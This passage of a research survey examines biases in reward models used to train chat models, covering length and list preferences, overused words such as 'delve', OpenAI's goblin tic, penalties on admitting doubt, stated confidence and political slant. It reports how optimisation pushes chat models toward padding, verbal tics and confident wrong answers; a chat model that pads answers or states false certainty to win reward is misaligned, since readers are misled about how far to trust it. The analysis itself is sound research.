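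The design of the new pairs probably explains much of this. The feature appears only in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to mark it down every time. That is close to right for features readers nearly always dislike, such as jargon. But readers like most lists, and the model's skew toward lists already matched theirs before retraining pushed it lower.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also combined the new data for length, jargon and vagueness. The skew toward length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above humans' 33.7%. The skew toward jargon fell to just over 23%, close to humans' 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

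Retraining on a thousand examples or fewer can noticeably shift the preferences of a reward model first trained on about 80,000. This is useful to developers, but it is weak evidence about where the preferences came from, because retraining could equally well weaken a preference that the starting network already had.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

A study that tests only five preselected features can't reveal a reward model's preferences for others. Wang and colleagues automated the search for such preferences and applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and dream interpretation, and had language models generate user prompts for each.

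For each topic the search then runs as follows.

1. Six open chat models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model looks at several answers to one prompt with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues don't mention reward-model bias in the instructions, so that it won't just list the biases it has read about. They also reverse the scores, so that the features the reward model likes look like faults.
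3. Another model rewrites answers to add each suggested feature. The reward model and the judge model compare the versions with and without it.
4. The search keeps the features that raise the score most and please the judge least, asks a language model for variations on them, and tests those in turn, for five rounds.

Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining candidates more strictly, using new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies so that one rewriter's habits couldn't produce a false result. After removing duplicates and anything that people wouldn't mind, they had 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They confirmed ten of these, meaning that on a final set of unseen prompts the reward model favoured the candidate and the judge disfavoured it, both at a strict significance level and with at least two of the three rewriters.

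Several of the 17 candidates concern layout. They include a "Notes:" subsection in the documentation of Python code, a short checklist for reporting bad behaviour to the police or a platform, and bullets of several sentences in lists of TikTok ideas, where short lines would work better.

Wang and colleagues also tested seven familiar formatting features directly. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the reward model favoured only one of them, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks, it strongly favoured lists as well. How-to guides consist of steps, so this preference looks more sensible than a preference for lists on all prompts. The two results also show that a test on mixed prompts can miss a strong preference that appears on only one kind of prompt.

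Wang and colleagues found by accident that the reward model favoured triple spaces between words. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and the search picked up "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a candidate. Such errors lowered the reward model's scores by 0.40 on average, and doubled words lowered them by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised scores by 0.91, though the judge still preferred it in 22% of pairs. Triple spacing raised them by only 0.41, but the judge hardly ever preferred it. When the researchers tried triple spacing on other topics, the reward model favoured it on more than half of those where a user would expect a conversational, plain-text answer.

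Probably no annotator wanted triple spaces, and few can have seen them. The preference looks like an accident of how the network generalizes, and nothing in the training comparisons corrected it. If a reward model can acquire one arbitrary preference this way, it can acquire others, so explanations that trace preferences to annotators or to the base model both have to allow for some that arise by accident.

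Such a preference may never affect what users see. Wang and colleagues point out that a chat model may not learn to produce text that it almost never wrote to begin with, and none of the sampled answers had triple spaces. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a feature by about 60. A feature that starts in one answer in a million would then appear in about 60 in a million, while one that starts in 10% of answers would appear in about 87%. Bold text and lists are already common in chat models' answers, and length and formatting tend to increase during training.

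To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues added artificial bonuses for lists, headings and openings such as "Sure" to a reward model's scores. The step that suggests features could find the rewarded ones even when the bonus was small compared with the random variation in scores. It did best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature. The search would therefore probably have found a large, general preference for a common kind of formatting, but it may have missed preferences for rare kinds.

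### Older and newer reward models

Skywork-V2-8B's lack of preference for lists on mixed prompts contrasts with the 89.5% skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Some of the difference may come from the measure, since Wang and colleagues report average score differences instead of skew. The prompts and rewrites also differ, because an instruction to make an answer "more structured" can add headings and bold text as well as a list. But the reward models have also changed.

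RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy setting, and the incorrect answer is in the Hard setting. A reward model that responded only to correctness would score the same on both. The figures below, in percent, come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on the newer series, and from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which also introduces a reward model trained on the version 0.2 data.

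| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Version 0.2 data, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Version 0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 49.3 | 21.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

The first and third rows show two of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. When the wrong answer had the fancier style, both chose correctly less than half the time, while Skywork-V2-8B, in the last row, chose correctly 86.5% of the time. Newer reward models can evidently depend on style much less than those behind the 89.5% figure.

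The table also bears on where style preferences come from. The Skywork-V2 models built on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a training pipeline and are about the same size, but the drop is twice as large for the Qwen model. If preference training alone determined how much style counts, the two drops should be much closer. However, a model that is better at recognizing correct answers can rely less on style as a clue, so the difference may reflect ability, or Meta's earlier preference training of the Llama model, more than a preference for formatting inherited from pretraining.

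### Do readers benefit from length and lists?

One defense of the reward models is that readers have good reasons to like longer, well-organized answers, because a list is easy to scan and a long answer can cover more. The human judgments in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study support this defense for lists but contradict it for length. In the length test, however, the judges compared an answer with a stretched version of itself, and in ordinary use longer answers often contain more information.

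Public rankings of chat models offer evidence from ordinary use. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fits a Bradley-Terry formula to its users' votes to give each model a strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the set of style differences between the two answers, and γ gives the effect of each difference on the vote. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, z is based on the difference divided by the sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). With γ in the formula, wins due to length no longer raise a model's estimated strength.

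Length affected votes far more than any of the three formatting features did. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

Other rankings have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time, and Arena's *sentiment control* also corrects for emoji and the emotional tone of an answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently on answers that draw on a web search, and in August 2025 the search ranking went back to the formula without the style correction by default.

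Arena's voters lean toward longer answers, while Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges mostly rejected them. The most likely explanation is that the voters were responding to what usually comes with length. The style correction can't confirm this, because it holds the identity of the two models constant but not the content of their answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when a question calls for reasoning, an answer that works through the steps will be both longer and better, and the correction will attribute some of its quality to style. They suggest randomized trials, which counterfactual pairs approximate. Arena's users may also have different tastes from paid crowd workers, in which case neither group is the right standard for everyone.

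If readers prefer longer answers for the information in them, rewarding length is a small error as long as longer answers do contain more information. The error grows once a chat model learns that padding earns the same reward.

Votes also don't reliably show what benefits readers, since people can prefer an answer that misleads them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The evaluators tended to rate answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors take more knowledge or effort to notice than brevity or bad grammar.

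Arena now defends style, writing that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since clear presentation is part of a good answer. But it worries that polish can hide mistakes, and in July 2026 it began to measure them directly. An automated system picks out the verifiable claims in an answer and checks them on the web. Users can then switch to a ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. In the ordinary text ranking, answers averaged five such claims, of which 87% were true. That is about 0.65 false claims per answer, and an answer with twice as many claims would average about 1.3 at the same accuracy.

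Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between winning votes and being accurate. Most of the models that users like best fall as accuracy gets more weight, though OpenAI's and xAI's models hold steady or rise. Arena notes that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while adding errors. A reward model trained on such votes would score the long answer higher without penalizing the errors voters missed.

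## Reward models' preference for particular words, hedging and confidence

A preference for particular words is harder to notice than one for length or lists, because a word like "delve" looks ordinary in a single answer and its overuse shows only across thousands. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched for such words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. Juzek and Ward excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human scientists did in abstracts of the same papers. This left 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing".

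ChatGPT probably didn't learn to overuse words like "delve" by imitating its training text, since these words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and research abstracts than in its own writing. Some commentators have suggested that "delve" is common in the English of the people who rate answers, for instance in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the 21 overused words they studied were especially frequent, but most of their samples contained only about a million words, too few to measure a rare word well.

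### Words that become common after pretraining

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of the small model Llama 3.2-3B. Meta only pretrained the Base version, but it also gave the Instruct version instruction tuning and preference training with DPO. Juzek and Ward gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and asked them to continue. GPT-4o then removed stray commentary, leaving about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. The table shows some of the words whose frequency differed most.

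| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Base used "nuanced" only once or twice, a rate of 0.6 per million, so one more occurrence would have cut the percentage increase sharply. Instruct still clearly used the word more often, with more than a hundred occurrences. "Radar" is on the list only because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct kept using the word where Base didn't.

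The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the Base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the original second halves of the abstracts. This suggests that the overuse mostly arises after pretraining.

That still leaves two candidates, instruction tuning and preference training. Juzek and Ward favour preference training because no other difference between the two versions is known to cause overused words. This is a weak reason, because a model presumably also learns the vocabulary of other language models when they wrote its instruction-tuning examples. Juzek and Ward's earlier study doesn't separate the two stages either. It measured how unpredictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to two versions of Llama 2. The abstracts and rewrites were about equally unpredictable to the pretrained version (1.62 and 1.63 on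 the study's entropy measure). ChatGPT's text was easier to predict for the chat version (0.89 against 1.05), but that version had gone through both stages. Separating their effects would take a copy of the model saved after instruction tuning and before preference training.

### Do annotators prefer these words?

If preference training is the cause, people who compare answers should tend to choose the ones with more of these words. To test this, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of texts that differed in vocabulary and little else. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. The researchers discarded any outside 90 to 110 words. They also discarded any that contained one of the 21 words from their earlier study, since many readers had learned to associate those with AI. They gave each word w in the remaining 8,710 abstracts a score,

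score(w) = (1/1000) · 100 · (f_I(w) − f_B(w)) / f_B(w),

where f_I and f_B are its frequencies in the Instruct and Base texts. This is the percentage increase divided by a thousand. One "nuanced" adds about 8.3 to an abstract's total, while one "of", which rose by 2%, adds 0.002. For each set of keywords they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs that differed most. The high versions averaged 7.2 and the low versions 1.7.

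The study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. Nine in ten were from Africa. Each person was asked to choose between the two abstracts in 20 of the pairs. Over 4,039 usable ratings, participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. If both versions were equally likely to be chosen, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be below 1%, according to a chi-square test.

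That test treats the ratings as independent, but they came from 213 people who gave about 19 each. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate and a very small p-value, but that p-value is for a comparison with 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, so the participants may have had no preference.

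The study also lost 187 of its 400 participants (46.8%), mostly because they failed attention checks. Excluding inattentive people is normal, and Juzek and Ward cite similar rates elsewhere, but here it could hide the effect under study. One of their explanations is that annotators skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the excluded participants may be the ones most like real annotators. The high-scoring abstracts might also contain other habits of AI writing, such as "It's not about X, it's about Y", though Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern.

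The results for "nuanced" fit poorly with Juzek and Ward's explanation. In pairs where the high-scoring abstract contained the word, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that readers saw the word as a mark of AI. Their earlier experiment, with 201 people in India, had a similar result. Over 607 ratings, participants slightly preferred abstracts without the 21 words, though the difference wasn't significant. They did significantly dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence (p = 0.023). In that earlier experiment, however, the researchers had told ChatGPT to include particular words, and forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract may have made it worse. The later experiment avoided this flaw.

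A barely measurable preference of 52.4% could become an obvious tic, with increases as large as those in the table, if the penalty on the chat model (β) is weak enough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.10. Training would then multiply the odds of the high-scoring abstract by about 2.6 with β at 0.1, and by about 120 with β at 0.02. But "nuanced" became about 84 times as common even though participants disliked it, and no value of β would turn a dislike into an increase. If preference training caused that increase, either the annotators must have differed from these participants, or the preference reached the model by a less direct route. Neither study scored the abstracts with a reward model, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

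### A habit that OpenAI traced to a reward

A developer can inspect its own rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

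The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which might have been enough to explain the creature words. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared answers the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without those words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

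This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet goblins also became more common without them, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to a feedback loop. Rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for later instruction tuning, and the next model learned the word from those examples. GPT-5.5's instruction-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tic words. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. It was already in training when OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid such words.

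This is better evidence than the Llama comparison that a reward can produce a verbal tic, because OpenAI examined the reward itself. But it doesn't prove that the reward favored the word "goblin". Playful answers are more likely to mention goblins, so a reward for playfulness in general would also score the goblin answers higher on average. Comparing the scores of the same answer with "goblin" and with a duller word, as in a counterfactual pair, would have settled this.

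OpenAI also doesn't say how it built the reward. It may have trained a reward model on people's choices, or had a language model grade answers against a description of the personality. The case therefore supports the view that optimization creates tics, but it is little evidence about whether annotators create them. It also makes the rival explanation for "nuanced" more plausible, since a model can learn a tic from another model's text during instruction tuning.

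### Vague answers and admissions of doubt

"Hedging" can mean making claims so vague that they can hardly be wrong, or stating plainly that one may be wrong. Reward models may favour the first and penalize the second. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models choose vague answers more often than people do, which fits the common claim that reward models favour hedging. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and that reward models learn to prefer confident assertion. It presents no new measurements, but several experiments have tested how reward models score such admissions.

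In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an early open reward model from OpenAssistant to score answers to questions about capital cities, phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements such as "It's" scored highest, at 4.03 on average. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored lowest, at −1.86. These responses were short phrases, unlike most answers in the training data, so the exact gaps may not carry over to full answers.

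The labels show the same tendency, but much more weakly. In four preference datasets behind this reward model, Zhou and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So these annotators showed no preference for certainty, contrary to the usual account, and only a mild aversion to doubt. That aversion may partly be a reaction to errors, if the unsure answers were more often wrong.

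About 47% of the texts that expressed doubt were labeled as chosen. A reward model that only matched this rate would score doubt about 0.1 points below a plain statement, but the OpenAssistant model scored it 5.9 points below. Some of that difference must come from the artificial test phrases. Still, the labels and the reward model lean in the same direction on doubt, which they did not on length.

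Comparing models from successive training stages also points to preference training. When Zhou and colleagues prompted three models from the GPT-3 family to express how sure they were, the pretrained and instruction-tuned models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the model trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty. Including the instruction-tuned model avoids the main weakness of the comparison between Llama Base and Instruct, although the three models may have differed in other ways.

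### Newer reward models and "I'm not entirely sure"

*One Bias After Another* repeated the test on five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one, with complete answers to questions that have a known solution. One version of each answer began "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". For a reward model that is competent at the task, the paper proposes this order:

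r(correct) ≥ r(correct, unsure) ≥ r(wrong, unsure) ≥ r(wrong).

A reward model should score a correct answer above a wrong one however the chat model phrases it, and a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. The first column of figures below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model loses, averaged over four sets of questions, when the correct answer expresses doubt. The other two columns show how often it ranks the answers correctly on school mathematics.

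| Reward model | Accuracy lost | Unsure correct beats plain wrong | Unsure wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 9.4 | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4% | 1.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 47.1% | 3.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 35.1% | 5.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 26.5% | 0.7% |

In mathematics, all five reward models scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one more than half the time. Four of them also nearly always preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with a warning, and the OpenAssistant model did so in most cases. Across all four sets of questions, the only model to reverse this second preference was the Allen Institute's, which preferred the wrong answer with the warning 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers.

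Skywork-V2-8B's preference for plain answers over hedged ones hardly depends on whether it can identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could pick out that answer itself, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

Skywork-V2-8B was also the reward model that depended least on style in RM-Bench, so reducing reward models' dependence on layout has not improved how they handle uncertainty. It lost more accuracy than the older OpenAssistant model, but that model was close to guessing on mathematics and had less accuracy to lose. The source of the penalty is unclear from these figures. The penalty is similar in size for Skywork models built on Qwen and on Llama, which is evidence against the base model as the source. But it is also similar for the Allen Institute's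 model, which was trained with a different pipeline, so the training pipeline doesn't clearly explain it either.

### Stated levels of confidence

A chat model can also state its confidence as a number or a grade. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answers from RewardBench, with a prompt that explained the scale. Reward models consistently preferred the high score, whether annotators had chosen or rejected the answer. Models trained with DPO showed the same preference in their implicit rewards.

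Chat models trained on such rewards state higher confidence. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned versions gave scores across the scale, while the versions further trained with PPO (a common reinforcement-learning algorithm) or DPO gave mostly high scores.

The obvious remedy, penalizing high confidence everywhere, would make the chat model underconfident when it is right. Leng and colleagues instead continued training the reward model on each answer with both a high and a low score attached. With c for a chosen answer and d for a rejected one, the loss is

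−log σ(r(c, high) − r(c, low)) − log σ(r(d, low) − r(d, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on bad ones. High confidence is therefore preferred in half of this data and rejected in the other half, whereas the unwanted feature in Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining data appeared only in rejected answers. On school mathematics, a Llama model trained with the corrected rewards had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) 6.44 points lower than one trained with ordinary rewards, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

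Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

r′ = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 point below average, the signs are reversed. The method's weakness is that it uses r as a proxy for correctness, so a fluent wrong answer with an above-average score still gets a bonus for high stated confidence.

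*One Bias After Another* uses a different kind of correction that needs no retraining. It averages the network's internal state over answers with "I'm not entirely sure", subtracts the average over answers without it, and scales the result to a vector p of length 1. It then removes the part of each new internal state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

Expressions of doubt now reduced accuracy by less than 2 points in all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The preference also now depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, Skywork-V2-8B preferred the version of a correct answer without an expression of doubt 65.4% of the time when it could identify the answer, and 33.7% when it couldn't. So the network already had some information about its own reliability, but a general bias against expressions of doubt had masked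 it.

The same paper tested stated confidence with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". A good reward model should prefer a higher label on questions where it can find the right answer. The correlation between label preference and accuracy was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B, 0.18 for the Qwen3 8B model in the same series and about zero for the OpenAssistant model. Removing the directions for these labels raised the Qwen model's correlation to 0.39 but lowered Skywork-V2-8B's to 0.13, presumably because those directions carried useful information in that model. Removing half of each component left Skywork-V2-8B's correlation unchanged. A developer would have to tune the correction for each reward model.

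### Between form and substance

Reward models favour hedging that makes an answer vague, but on questions with known answers they mostly penalize hedging that admits doubt. A chat model trained on such rewards could become both vaguer and more confident. For example, "Many factors can affect heart health" sounds certain but commits to almost nothing.

An admission of doubt resembles a tic in that it leaves the answer unchanged. A model can answer that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott with or without adding that it isn't certain. *One Bias After Another* corrected this bias easily, and most of the phrase's effect lay along a single direction, which also suggests that reward models respond to the phrase largely as a surface cue. The same approach failed for sycophancy, where it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects such as less agreement with users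 who were right.

Expressions of certainty and doubt affect whether readers rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was a plain statement, and to look it up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. A reward model that favours plain statements therefore favours answers that readers treat as certain.

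Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In a follow-up with 50 questions, a simulated assistant gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20. Its wording was reliable again on the later questions, but participants made the right decision only 86% of the time. Another group, whose assistant had been wrongly hesitant five times, recovered to 98%. Unlike an unnecessary list, a statement of confidence indicates how far to trust the answer, and a reward model that scores it as style will misjudge it.

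A general penalty on doubt favours no side, but it could make a value slant worse. All these experiments with reward models used questions or answers that researchers could sort into better and worse. A question such as whether the law should mandate paid family leave has no agreed correct answer, and "I'm not sure" may be the most accurate reply. If the penalty applies to such questions too, it would push a chat model to take a position, and any political preference the reward model has could then determine which one.

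## Political leanings of reward models

The main evidence that reward models have political preferences comes from Fulay and colleagues. Their dataset has 13,855 pairs of opposing political statements, including the two on paid family leave. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs in batches of 50 and gave each a topic label. In one pair on policing, one statement calls for reform to address systemic racism and excessive force, and the other calls for giving law enforcement more support and power. Two of the researchers read random samples and found that every statement in them was political and suited to its side.

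The researchers also had language models classify the statements. Gemma-2B-instruct, a small model from Google, gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average 65% probability of being conservative. A few right-leaning statements expressed a conservative view in liberal vocabulary, such as one about parents' "freedom to choose early childhood education options".

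The three reward models that favoured the left-leaning statements were OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model (also used in the tests on expressions of doubt), a 3-billion-parameter model from the RAFT project, and the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. The gap between scores for left- and right-leaning statements, relative to the spread of each model's scores, was widest for UltraRM, the largest of the three. But the models also differed in their preference data, so size may not be the reason.

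### Reward models trained only on facts

Ordinary preference data may reflect people's political tastes. To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained a second set of reward models on pairs of true and false statements, teaching them to score the true ones higher. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives two examples: the British Museum is in London (true), and the Danube is the longest river in Africa (false). The pairs came from four datasets. FEVER covers facts from Wikipedia, SciQ covers science, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to draw false answers from language models. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, a set of 4,000 simple true and false statements.

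The reward models were built from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that are only pretrained, and trained on four datasets. Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset. The slant usually grew with model size, but this may not be due to size alone, because the researchers adjusted every parameter of the smallest model and trained only a small set of added parameters for the two larger ones.

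Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the slant. One was that the factual datasets contained political content. They searched the datasets by keyword, read the matches, and found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the others. It included 35 science questions on climate change, one of which asks for the main cause of recent warming (human actions). They removed this material before training, but the slant still appeared.

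The other possible explanation for the slant was style. Suppose that false statements contain "not" more often than true ones, and that right-leaning statements contain it more often than left-leaning ones. A reward model that learned to score statements with "not" lower would then score right-leaning statements lower without representing anything about politics. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a much simpler classifier, which uses only single words and sequences of two or three words, on each dataset. If it leaned the same way as the neural reward models, wording alone would be enough to explain the slant. It did on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but on the other three datasets its lean had no clear relation to that of the neural models.

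So style can produce a political slant, but it probably doesn't explain most of this one. The result on the fourth dataset matters for the shared-source claim because it suggests how a preference for certain words, learned from apolitical text, could become a preference for one party's positions. The three negative results don't rule out a stylistic cause, because a classifier limited to three-word sequences can't detect a cautious tone or a formal register, and either might be more common in both true and left-leaning statements.

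Fulay and colleagues don't settle where the slant comes from. But nobody labelling these facts had to choose between political positions, so a reward model can lean left without left-leaning annotators. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who wasn't involved, suggested to MIT News that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one purpose can bring out unintended biases. On that account, Pythia already associated true-sounding statements with left-leaning ones, and training on facts strengthened its preference for both.

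### How the slant varies by topic

Fulay and colleagues also fitted a regression to measure the slant on each topic. In simplified form,

reward = a(model) + b(topic) + (m + d(topic)) · R + error,

where R is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The terms a and b absorb each model's and each topic's general level of scores. The main effect m is the gap between right and left on a reference topic, and d is how far the gap on another topic differs from that.

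For the ordinary reward models, m is −0.516. Adding the climate change term of −0.855 gives a full gap of −1.371, in favour of the left. Adding the taxation term of +0.641 gives a full gap of +0.125, in favour of the right. The table lists these sums for nine of the 15 topics.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Trained only on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
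| Infrastructure | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The ordinary reward models lean left on 14 of the 15 topics. They lean right on taxation, but the lean is small enough to be noise, since the standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to +0.4. For climate change, the interval is about −1.7 to −1.05.

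The gap of 1.37 on climate comes from a regression that pools raw scores across reward models, so no single model necessarily has that gap. If one did, the Bradley-Terry formula would translate it into an 80% preference for the left-leaning climate statement. The regression's a(model) term corrects for differences in average score but not in spread, so the model with the widest spread influences the result most. For the same reason, the slant in the left-hand column can't meaningfully be called ten times as strong as the slant in the right-hand one.

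The ranking of topics is easier to compare, and it differs a good deal between the reward models trained on facts and the ordinary ones. Across all 15 topics, the two sets of gaps correlate at only about 0.16. Fulay and colleagues name labor unions among the topics with the strongest left lean and the death penalty among those where it is weakest or reversed, but both descriptions fit the models trained on facts much better than the ordinary ones. If both sets of models had learned the same general liberal lean, the same topics should stand out in each. The rankings may differ because the starting networks differ, or because the ordinary models' preference data added its own slant.

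### Problems with scoring bare statements

A test set written by a language model may contain that model's habits. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two sides similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. Some pairs differ in more than politics. In one, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning one claims that those rights undermine traditional values. A reward model trained to avoid disparaging groups might prefer the first for its tone. The dataset phrases each issue in many ways, which reduces the influence of any one wording but doesn't help if the two sides differ in tone throughout. Fulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such a difference.

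Reward models normally score answers to questions, so a bare political statement is an unusual input for them. Testing only such statements also leaves out the answer many chat models would give, which is an account of both sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests that force chat models to agree or disagree with a statement. These tests can't distinguish a model with liberal views from one that gives both sides when allowed and otherwise falls back on answers that happen to count as liberal.

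Suppose a reward model gives a left-leaning answer 1.0, a right-leaning answer 0.5 and a balanced one 3.0. It would look consistently left-leaning on Fulay and colleagues' pairs. If a chat model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β is 0.5, after training it would give the balanced answer 97.6% of the time, the left-leaning one 1.8% and the right-leaning one 0.7%. The left-leaning answer would be almost three times as likely as the right-leaning one, but users would seldom see this slant unless they pressed the chat model to pick a side. Scoring a balanced answer alongside each pair would show whether actual reward models behave like this.

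The statements also reflect American politics, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, and all three ordinary reward models are from 2023. Later work only partly addresses these objections.

### Newer reward models and their training data

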